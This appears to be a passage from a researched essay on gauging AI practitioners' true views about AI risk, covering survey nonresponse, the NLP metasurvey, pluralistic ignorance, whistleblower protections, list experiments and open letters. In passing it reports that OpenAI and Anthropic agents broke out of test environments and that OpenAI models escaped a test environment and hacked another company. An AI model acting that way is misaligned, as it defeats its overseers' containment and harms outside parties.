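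The reason people give for not responding isn't always the whole reason. AI Impacts notes that someone who says they have no time might have found 15 minutes if they were more worried about the subject. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) also lists a topic's importance to people as one of the things that affect whether they take part.

### What a low response rate shows

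Research on surveys in general gives little support for ignoring every survey below some minimum response rate. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) brought together 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias and found that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to the size of the bias.

Meng's identity explains how this can happen. A low response rate multiplies the correlation between responding and opinion, so it adds little error when that correlation is close to zero. The correlation also varies by question, so one survey can be accurate on some subjects and badly wrong on others. Pew Research Center found that American telephone polls greatly overstate how many people take part in community life, because people who join things also tend to answer surveys. This had little effect on the polls' political results, since joiners and non-joiners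 have fairly similar politics. A survey of AI researchers might likewise be accurate about their views on open-source models and misleading about their views on extinction.

Later studies disagree about how far to trust surveys with low response rates. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, found that surveys with higher response rates tend to represent their populations better. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and found that bias had not grown as response rates fell. But they measured bias by the balance of men and women among respondents, which may reveal little about bias in opinions. They also limit their conclusions to the kind of survey they studied, carefully run national surveys of the general public, which are very different from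 a mass email to AI researchers.

Jabkowski and colleagues accept that the *largest possible* bias grows as the response rate falls, as the worst-case limits for London also show. A result based on a 4% response rate can still be right, but it needs more support from other evidence.

### What to demand before accepting a majority

The first step is to calculate how many times as likely to answer as everyone else the people in the majority would have to be for the true share to be only 50%. The table gives this ratio for seven results. Its last column shows what the true share would be if people who agreed were 1.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else. That roughly matches the largest gap Grace's team measured, in which researchers in general were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as those in industry.

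| Result | Survey | Respondents who agreed | Ratio at which the true share is 50% | True share if the ratio is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits match or exceed its risks | London | 87% | 6.7 | 81% |
| False information deserves substantial or extreme concern | Expert Survey | 86% | 6.1 | 79% |
| AI safety research deserves higher priority | Expert Survey | 70% | 2.3 | 59% |
| Good results from superhuman AI are likelier than bad | Expert Survey | 68.3% | 2.2 | 57% |
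| An extremely bad outcome has at least a 5% chance | Expert Survey | 57.8% | 1.4 | 46% |
| AI's benefits exceed its risks | London | 54% | 1.2 | 42% |
| AGI is inevitable | London | 51% | 1.04 | 39% |

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, which would make the true shares higher. After correcting for a bias of this size, the top four majorities would still be majorities, but the bottom three would not. A writer who quotes one of those three as the view of "most researchers" needs separate evidence that people on both sides were about equally likely to respond.

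Only the survey team can supply much of that evidence. It should publish the invitation and the number of people at every stage, from emails sent to answers analysed, so that readers can calculate the response rate. It should also compare respondents with non-respondents, as Grace's team did, and report whether people who answered only after the last reminder thought differently from those who answered at once. If the late respondents are calmer or more worried than the early ones, people who never answered may differ even more in the same direction.

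The best evidence would come from the non-respondents. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating what difference it makes. A team could choose 200 non-respondents at random, offer each a few hundred dollars and ask a single question. If nearly all of them replied, their answers would be better evidence of whether a majority exists than the 4,260 the team already has. If 70% of them agreed with the London majority, with a margin of error of about six points, agreement among non-respondents would be well above the critical 48%.

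## Checking what practitioners believe about each other

If most practitioners are moderates who keep quiet, people who judge the field by what they hear should underestimate how many moderates it contains. A metasurvey can test this by asking people for their own view and then for their guess at the share of colleagues who hold it. The difference between the average guess and the actual share shows how far the group misjudges itself, and in which direction.

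If there is a silent majority, the actual share should be above half and the average guess well below it. If both numbers are high, the majority exists and the field knows about it. If the guess is high but the actual share is low, people believe in a majority that doesn't exist.

A metasurvey of practitioners doesn't test what outsiders believe. People who work together may know that most of them are moderates, while newspaper readers imagine that engineers are all terrified or all reckless. But Dash says people in tech keep quiet for fear of hurting their careers. If they also keep quiet around colleagues, their colleagues should misjudge them too.

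### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael and colleagues ran a metasurvey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. They modelled it on surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects "what most people think most people think". The target population was people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, and publication records put their number at 6,323. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in the target group, about 5% of that population.

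Respondents rated each statement "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The team left out a neutral option to make people consider where they stood, and told them to pick a weak answer if they leaned even slightly to one side. Anyone who couldn't decide could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer. Fewer than one in five did so on any statement, and the published percentages exclude them. The format suits a metasurvey because it gives people a single percentage to guess. It is a poor way to count moderates because someone near the middle is counted with people who have strong opinions.

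After each group of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of the target population would agree at least weakly. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team used the midpoint of each range. The table shows 12 of the 32 statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actually agreed | Error in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | 30 points too high |
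| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% | 29 too low |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% | 23 too low |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | 22 too high |
| Most research published in NLP is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | 19 too low |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% | 19 too low |
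| NLP research will have a positive effect on the world | 71% | 87% | 16 too low |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | 16 too low |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | 6 too low |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | 2 too low |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% | 1 too high |
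| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | None |

The largest error concerned scaling, which means making models bigger and training them on more data and computing power. Respondents thought their colleagues were split almost evenly over whether scaling would be enough, but only about one in six believed it. On the questions about AGI and catastrophe, the same respondents' average guess was almost exactly right. Since their accuracy varied so much by subject, a metasurvey about scaling is weak evidence of whether the field misjudges its own views on extinction or regulation.

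Even when respondents badly misjudged the size of a majority, they usually knew which side it was on. Their guesses about benchmarks were far too low, for example, but they still guessed that most of the field agreed. The average guess put the majority on the wrong side for only five of the 32 statements, and on three of those the real split was within two points of even. The other two look like true silent majorities. Two thirds of respondents thought most NLP research was of dubious value, and 61% expected linguistics or cognitive science to shape a leading system, but on average respondents guessed that each was a minority opinion. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less willing to speak up, or that colleagues hear them and assume they are unusual.

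### How much the guesses reveal

People who have no idea how their colleagues think will tend to guess about 50%, which produces large errors when opinion is lopsided and small ones when it is evenly divided. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility because very few issues turned out to be more divisive than respondents expected. The pattern appears across the whole survey, where actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89% but average guesses stayed between 35% and 73%.

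Some of the accuracy on AGI may therefore be luck, since 57% and 58% are both close to 50%. The guess about catastrophe is better evidence of knowledge, because respondents put agreement at 37%, well below half, and the actual figure was 36%.

The average guess can also be close to correct when many individual guesses are far off. The average guess about government regulation was only six points too low, but 31% of respondents predicted that at most a fifth of the field would favour it, when two-fifths did.

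Individual guesses were poor. Going by the published results, someone who chose "40–60%" for every statement would have been wrong by 16 to 17 points on average. When the team sorted respondents by how confident they were in their predictions, every group did worse than that. The "slightly confident" did best, with an average error of 18.5 points, and the "completely confident" did worst, with 20.9. The difference is small, and only 5% of respondents, or about 16 people, were completely confident. It would therefore be rash to conclude that confidence makes people worse judges, though it certainly didn't make them better ones. The average of everyone's guesses did beat always choosing "40–60%", with an error of about 12 points, because guesses that were too high partly cancelled out those that were too low.

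The sample could also have produced some of the gaps. Respondents were guessing about all 6,323 researchers, while the "actual" figures describe only the 327 who answered. If those 327 were unusual, a correct guess about the field would look like a mistake. The guess of 47% on scaling could be right only if researchers who rejected the statement were more than four times as likely to take part as those who accepted it, which is hard to believe. The guess of 48% on dubious research would require a ratio of only 2.2, and people with complaints about their field may well be keener to fill in a survey about it.

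A shortage of people from industry can't explain why support for drawing on other disciplines was so much higher than people guessed. The average guess was 53%, but 68% of people in industry and 85% of academics agreed.

However, this agreement may not mean much. If 82% of researchers want more work that draws on other disciplines, it is odd that they don't do more of it. Michael and colleagues suggest wishful thinking as one explanation, where people like the idea but don't know how to get results from it. They also warn that some answers fall between belief and signalling. Someone who thinks the whole field is devoted to scale may agree that scale gets "too much" attention partly in protest. In that case, a mistaken idea of what colleagues think has affected the person's own answer.

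### Why people misjudge their colleagues

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. In a classic 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton students about drinking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that reconstructs psychology experiments to test AI simulations of their participants, describes three of the surveys, with 468 students in all. Students rated their own comfort with campus drinking and then the average student's, and rated their own lower. In one survey the researchers varied which rating came first, and the gap appeared in both orders. This makes question order somewhat less of a concern for the NLP metasurvey, in which everyone gave their own view first.

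The usual explanation is that people know their own doubts but see only other people's behaviour. For example, a student who dislikes heavy drinking smiles at a party, sees everyone else smiling, and concludes that they are enjoying themselves. People can create the same misperception by stating views they don't hold because of social or professional pressure, which is called preference falsification, but they can also create it by staying silent.

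The effect extends beyond students. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) cites studies that looked for it among prison officers and in white people's estimates of white support for racial segregation. *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2025 study led by Sandra Geiger that surveyed more than 3,500 people in 11 countries. In every country, participants underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that humans are causing climate change. The gap was smallest in Indonesia, at 7.5 points, and among the largest in Brazil, at 20.8. Geiger argues that the error persists because people who hear nobody talk about climate change conclude that nobody cares and keep quiet themselves.

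Showing participants the true figures did little to make them more willing to speak up, support climate policies or live more sustainably. If AI practitioners are similar, publishing proof of a moderate majority might not make its members more willing to speak up.

A second, opposite error is the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own opinion. Enthusiasts and worried researchers each think most of their colleagues agree with them.

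AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that researchers' forecasts of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people varied enormously. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Yet more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. Many probably assumed their own forecast was typical, although "not much" could mean five years to one person and 25 to another.

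The false consensus effect can't explain the error about scaling. If people had projected their own opinions, the large majority who rejected the statement would have guessed low, and so would the group as a whole. Suppose all of the 17% who accepted it chose the highest range, which counts as 90%. For the overall average to reach 47%, the other 83% must still have guessed an average of about 38%. Even on that generous assumption, people who rejected the view thought more than twice as many colleagues held it as really did, which is pluralistic ignorance.

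They may have got the idea from social media. In the metasurvey, 18% of respondents said they routinely posted about research on Twitter, 58% followed it but didn't often post, and 21% rarely or never used it for this. Most of the field was therefore reading posts by fewer than a fifth of its members. The true share of posters may be even lower, since Michael and colleagues recruited many respondents through Twitter. Someone who posts ten times a day also takes up as much of a feed as ten people who post once.

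Differences in who posts can make a view seem much more common than it is. If half of the scaling enthusiasts posted routinely, along with about 11% of everyone else, posters would make up 18% of the field, but 47% of them would be enthusiasts. A reader who took the posters for a fair sample would then put enthusiasts at 47% of the field, which was the average guess in the metasurvey. These posting rates are invented, and the real ones may have been quite different, but they show that a view held by one researcher in six can look like the view of half the field without anyone exaggerating.

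Traces of this appear in the answers about anonymous peer review. The main NLP conferences restricted authors from circulating papers under review, and researchers argued intensely about the policy on Twitter. Respondents guessed that 51% of the field thought anonymity was worth the restrictions, but 63% actually did. The policy's critics had apparently made themselves seem more numerous than they were.

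Researchers can also overestimate their colleagues' pessimism. Respondents underestimated by 16 percentage points how many colleagues thought NLP had been good for the world so far, which led Michael and colleagues to suspect that pessimists were overrepresented in public debate. So in 2022, NLP researchers thought their field was both more devoted to scaling and more pessimistic about NLP's effects than it was.

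### Opinions that have aged, and later metasurveys

Michael and colleagues finished collecting answers months before the release of ChatGPT, so these opinions are out of date. In the 2023 version of their paper, they noted that views might have shifted, since more training data had brought further gains and the best models also relied on new techniques. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

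Expert opinion can change in much less than four years. The institute asked its panel the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The 17% on scaling is therefore not good evidence of what NLP researchers believe today, though the method still works as well as it did.

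In 2024, AE Studio, a company interested in neglected approaches to AI safety, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents rated statements beginning "I think" on a five-point scale, then rated the same statements by how well they described what the community as a whole believes.

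Respondents, who were professionally concerned with AI risk, were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years, and respondents wrongly believed that the community did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, when most respondents rejected that idea. On timing, they were more moderate than they thought each other to be. But more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they were not moderate about everything.

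These mistakes, which AE Studio calls a kind of false consensus effect, are better described as pluralistic ignorance, because respondents attributed to the community a view that most of them did not hold. The format is also less exact than Michael's, since someone can "somewhat agree" that the community as a whole expects AGI soon while thinking that only 55% of its members do. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on two online forums, so the results may not hold for alignment researchers who don't use those forums.

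People may also misjudge a community by inferring its beliefs from what its richest members fund. In the company's parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, respondents predicted that their community would rank AI risk and other threats to human survival as the most promising causes, but the community actually preferred global health and animal welfare. The predictions were closer to how the movement's big funders spend their money. Something similar could have happened in NLP, where engineers who saw large companies spend billions on ever larger models could easily have concluded that most of their colleagues approved.

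*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts when computers with subjective experience would appear and how much of the public would believe in them. It also asked the experts to predict their peers' answers. The survey is a poor test of how well practitioners know each other, because only 18 of the 67 were experts in AI research or policy and only two worked in industry.

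Some recent polls ask for a community's opinions without testing whether its members know what the others think. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, from 2026, began because people had "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". The polls asked only for respondents' own views, so they can show where the community stands but not whose intuitions were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question uses the panel's future opinion to decide whether a forecast has come true so, despite resembling a metasurvey, it doesn't measure how well panelists know each other's present views.

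### Speaking for a majority

People who claim to speak for a majority, as Dash, Coxon and LeCun did, can make all these errors. The false consensus effect can lead them to assume that colleagues they have never met agree with them. Anyone who makes such a claim online also belongs to the minority who post, and hears back mostly from others who do.

Long experience in a field doesn't prevent people from misjudging their colleagues' views. Of the metasurvey's respondents, 41% were faculty or senior managers, 39% had published more than 20 papers in the field, and 96% had attended one of its main events in the previous three years. As a group, they still overestimated support for scaling by 30 points.

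A claimant's own past silence doesn't help them judge what colleagues believe either. Someone who hid their worries for years knows that hiding is possible, and may start to assume that every calm colleague is hiding worries too. A contented engineer can make the same mistake by assuming that colleagues who sound alarmed are only following fashion.

Any large survey could test these claims with one extra question. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If Grace's team had also asked them what share of the other respondents would do so, an average guess of 30% would have suggested that the worried were the silent majority, while a guess of 80% would have meant that researchers overestimated how worried their field was.

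## Finding out what practitioners will not say in public

A metasurvey works only if people report their own views honestly, and some may not dare to. An engineer who never mentions extinction may be terrified of it but afraid to say so. Or he may think the subject is nonsense but not want to quarrel with a frightened boss, or he may never have given it much thought. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues in 2025 that most AI researchers probably don't even think about AI taking over AI research.

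### The 2024 letter and the contracts behind it

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such agreements distort what outsiders hear, because a former employee who signs one can praise the company's caution but can't criticise its recklessness.

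That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

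Only seven of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The other six stayed anonymous even though the letter asked for the right to speak. Some signatories of a much larger letter in July 2026 also withheld their names. The 2024 letter is good evidence that some staff felt gagged, but we can't tell from 13 people how many of their colleagues felt the same, or what those colleagues would have said.

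### Whistleblower protection since 2024

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. The text published by FindLaw forbids frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, such a risk must be foreseeable and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

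LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees who report violations of it, but protects reports of dangers that break no law only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that second group. Legislators dropped contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* reports that companies must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

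A federal equivalent, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, after its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover contractors and former employees, and would bar employers from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out that it does not explicitly protect equity, does nothing for employees whose visas depend on their jobs, and does not cover warnings made directly to the public.

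Both measures cover reporting a danger to managers or authorities. They would do little for a researcher who posts online that AI might kill everyone, and nothing for one who posts that colleagues are exaggerating the danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said that senior people who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He had some basis for saying this, since he had spent about three years in research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. But only about four months of that were at Anthropic, and nobody else can check the conversations he described.

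He also described staff at the two companies differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but felt "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right about OpenAI, many people building AI there are less alarmed than his broader statement about "the people building AI" suggests.

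Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's complaint: the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure they are under. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would force companies to cut corners. He also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI.

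Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him. So did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and said he was speaking personally. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Marks as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports support from Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. Steele wrote that the industry needed to slow down. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks, but that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans.

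These replies show that some Anthropic staff could express extreme worry under their own names while employed there, which counts against the idea that the company silences everyone who is alarmed. The replies don't show how many people agree, and "could kill us all" is easy to accept, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can endorse it as sincerely as Hubinger, who puts it above 10%.

Marks's remark about seniority might mean that people who know more about the systems are more worried. But senior staff may feel safer voicing a worry that their juniors share, or the most worried people may have joined early and been promoted since. An anonymous survey that recorded seniority and length of service could help distinguish between these explanations.

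Lambert criticised how far the extinction warnings had spread, but he still thought many employees of frontier companies held views similar to Coxon's. He called them "a substantial group" but wasn't sure they were a majority.

### Pressure in both directions

Staff who want to warn the public have to consider their careers. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, colleagues with their own objections may take the timing as a warning.

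Owning shares in an AI company can discourage employees from speaking candidly about danger or encourage them to exaggerate it. Axios reports that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of talking up danger to raise their valuations. If the critics are right, employees with shares would profit from sounding alarmed. But speaking out can also put a share sale at risk. After Coxon resigned, David Sacks, who chairs a council of scientific advisers to the president, demanded that Anthropic's stock-market listing wait for an investigation of Coxon's claims. Employees hoping to sell shares after the listing therefore had a good reason to say nothing.

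People who warn about AI also face attacks online. Lambert wrote that several factions had made a scapegoat of Coxon, using personal details and data about his social media account. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after the resignation. Some were insults, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others were ordinary policy arguments, such as that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, so the total includes more than abuse. Johnston, who openly sides with those giving the warnings, searched only for attacks on that side, so we can't tell from the data whether people who dismiss the danger get similar treatment.

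Within the frontier companies, the sceptics may be the quiet ones. Lambert reports a common view among his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic that people at those companies work with "a religious energy". That is second-hand and unflattering, but if it is even partly true, an engineer who finds the talk of extinction silly would hesitate to say so at lunch. Saying so publicly after Coxon's post would have meant contradicting the company's own head of alignment science. Both critics The Next Web quoted worked elsewhere, which could mean that few people inside disagreed with Coxon or that few were willing to say so.

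### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" and set out the theory in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In Kuran's account, people weigh the discomfort of hiding what they think against the consequences of saying it. Those consequences depend largely on how many others have already spoken, since one dissenter is easier to punish than a hundred. Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months.

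Public statements can misrepresent private opinion. Suppose ten engineers are all privately worried about AI. The first will speak up alone, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first engineer speaks and the rest follow one by one. If the second engineer instead waits for two colleagues, the first speaks and nobody follows. An observer would count ten worried engineers in the first case and only one in the second, although all ten are equally worried in both.

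People can also pretend to be worried when they aren't. Once ten engineers have said they are alarmed, an eleventh who isn't worried may say she is too, to avoid being the odd one out.

Johnston describes the reaction to Coxon as a "preference cascade", in which people reveal, one after another, what they had thought all along. That may be right, but other explanations would also account for the posts. Some people may have changed their minds that summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, and others may have joined in because alarm had become fashionable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the same people privately thought before the resignation.

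### List experiments

In a list experiment, researchers estimate how many people hold a sensitive opinion without learning which individuals hold it. Suppose they want to know how many employees of frontier companies agree that "My company should stop training more powerful models." (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.)

They randomly divide 1,000 employees into two groups of 500. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I work from home at least one day a week." Each person reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus the sensitive one. The first group agrees with an average of 1.9 statements, and the second with 2.3.

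Since the groups are random, both should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The difference must then come from the fifth statement, which adds one to the count of everyone who agrees with it:

2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, so about 40% agree.

The technique costs a great deal of precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the standard deviation of the counts is about 1 in each group, the margin of error is

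1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points either way. The true share could be anything from 28% to 52%, so the researchers still couldn't say whether a majority wanted to stop. If all 1,000 people had answered a direct question, the margin would have been 3 points. The list experiment is only as precise as a direct question to about 60 people, and bringing its margin down to 3 points would take about 17,000.

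The method also fails to protect some respondents. Anyone in the second group who answers "five" has admitted to the sensitive opinion, and anyone who answers "zero" has denied it. Researchers can make both answers rare by including harmless statements that few people would accept together, such as one in favour of working at home and another in favour of working in the office. This also makes the counts vary less, and if the standard deviation fell to 0.7, the margin would shrink to about 9 points. But a statement about stopping AI still stands out in a list about office life, and a nervous employee may report one fewer than the true number.

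To test whether people are hiding this opinion, the researchers could also ask the first group directly, after the list, whether the company should stop. If 25% said yes, compared with 40% in the list experiment, the 15-point gap would be an estimate of the share of people who hide the opinion when asked openly. Its margin of error would be about 13 points, so the gap would only just be distinguishable from zero.

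They should also run a second experiment with a statement such as "My colleagues exaggerate the danger of AI." Otherwise they could find only the kind of hidden opinion they first tested for.

### Randomised response

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. In one common version, each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. An employee who says "yes" to stopping AI training can always claim to have rolled a 1.

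The researchers don't know who rolled what, but they know how often each number should come up. If *p* is the true share who hold the opinion, then

share who say "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*.

Suppose 40% say "yes". Subtracting the forced sixth (16.7%) leaves 23.3%, and dividing that by 4/6 gives 35%. With 1,000 people the margin of error is about 5 points, which is wider than for a direct question but much narrower than for the list experiment.

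The extra precision comes with weaker protection for respondents. Of the 1,000 people, 400 say "yes". About 233 of them were free to answer and hold the opinion. The other 167 or so said "yes" because they rolled a 1, and 35% of those, or about 58, also hold it. So around 291 of the 400, or 73%, really want to stop. An employer who got hold of one person's "yes" couldn't prove that the person held the opinion, but would have good reason to suspect it.

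Some people also refuse to follow the instructions. An enthusiast who rolls a 1 may not want to say "yes" to something he finds absurd. If everyone who rolled a 1 without holding the opinion said "no", and everyone else followed the instructions, only 29% of the sample would say "yes", and the formula would give an estimate of about 19% instead of 35%.

Trust is harder to win online, where an employee may suspect that the survey software records the roll of a virtual die. Researchers can ask people to roll a real die at home instead.

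The 2023 Expert Survey, the University College London survey and the NLP metasurvey all questioned researchers directly. Using either technique on frontier staff would require finding enough of them. Saeri's team found only nine, whereas the invented list experiment used 1,000. The companies could reach that many, but staff with something to hide are least likely to trust a survey from their employer.

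### What anonymous interviews add

Anonymous interviews need far fewer people. For their 2025 interviews on the automation of AI research, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team removed participants' names and let them skip questions and review their quotes before publication.

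The frontier researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

The interviews also give some idea of which opinions are awkward to voice, and where. All the participants at frontier companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and were encouraged to do so. One had been impressed that leaders raised their worries unprompted. By contrast, a doctoral student said that anyone who brought up such scenarios in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A frontier researcher said academics couldn't talk about them for fear of losing funding, though that is an outsider's description of academia.

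The disagreement between the two groups may therefore partly reflect what each can comfortably say. Participants suggested other causes: frontier staff have watched first-hand as sceptical predictions failed, "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies, and investors reward exaggeration. A survey with fixed answers would probably have missed most of these explanations, but 25 conversations can't show how much each one matters.

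Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but this does not mean that 80% of all AI researchers would. The team recruited seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops, several of them on related topics. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. People chosen this way are likely to take the subject seriously. Even among the 182 invited, the share who would have named the risk could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on how the 157 who were not interviewed would have answered.

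Turning conversations into numbers also takes judgment. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal use. In the detailed results, only 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer are in the "expects internal" group, with six more in a "nuanced" group. Because the two descriptions differ slightly, a large majority can fit one while only half fit the other.

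Anonymity has limits in such a small field. The interviewers knew who they were talking to, and a colleague might recognise a participant's favourite argument. The published appendix names one doctoral student's university. Someone whose opinion was dangerous to voice might have declined the invitation or softened their answers.

Interviews are more useful for deciding what a larger anonymous survey should ask. In a list experiment at universities, the sensitive statement could be "AI may soon improve itself explosively." At frontier companies, it could be that progress will stay gradual and easy to observe, a view that one of the seven frontier researchers expressed.

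## Reading open letters and petitions

An open letter shows that many people accept one short text, but it gives much less detail than anonymous interviews about what else each of them believes. The number of signatures is a minimum for how many people were willing to endorse the text on that date, since others may have agreed without signing. Unlike a survey, a letter has no random sample and no way to answer "no", so the count can't show how many people disagree.

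Even the minimum depends on the signatures being genuine. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has organised several letters about AI, checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names before publishing them.

### A request for tools

Staff at frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

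The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Someone who wanted the tools to exist could sign even if they believed the world would probably never need them.

Several headlines lost this distinction. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by Gold, began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and gave the actual request only in the next sentence. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* explained below the headline that the request was "explicitly not a stop". Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, described the tools as regulation. Metz and Ghaffary, in Bloomberg's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, kept the condition by adding "if needed".

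Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". That is probably true of the people he talked to, but others wanted much more than the text requested. On launch day 70 signatories had added public comments, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, preserves. Their opinions covered a wide range:

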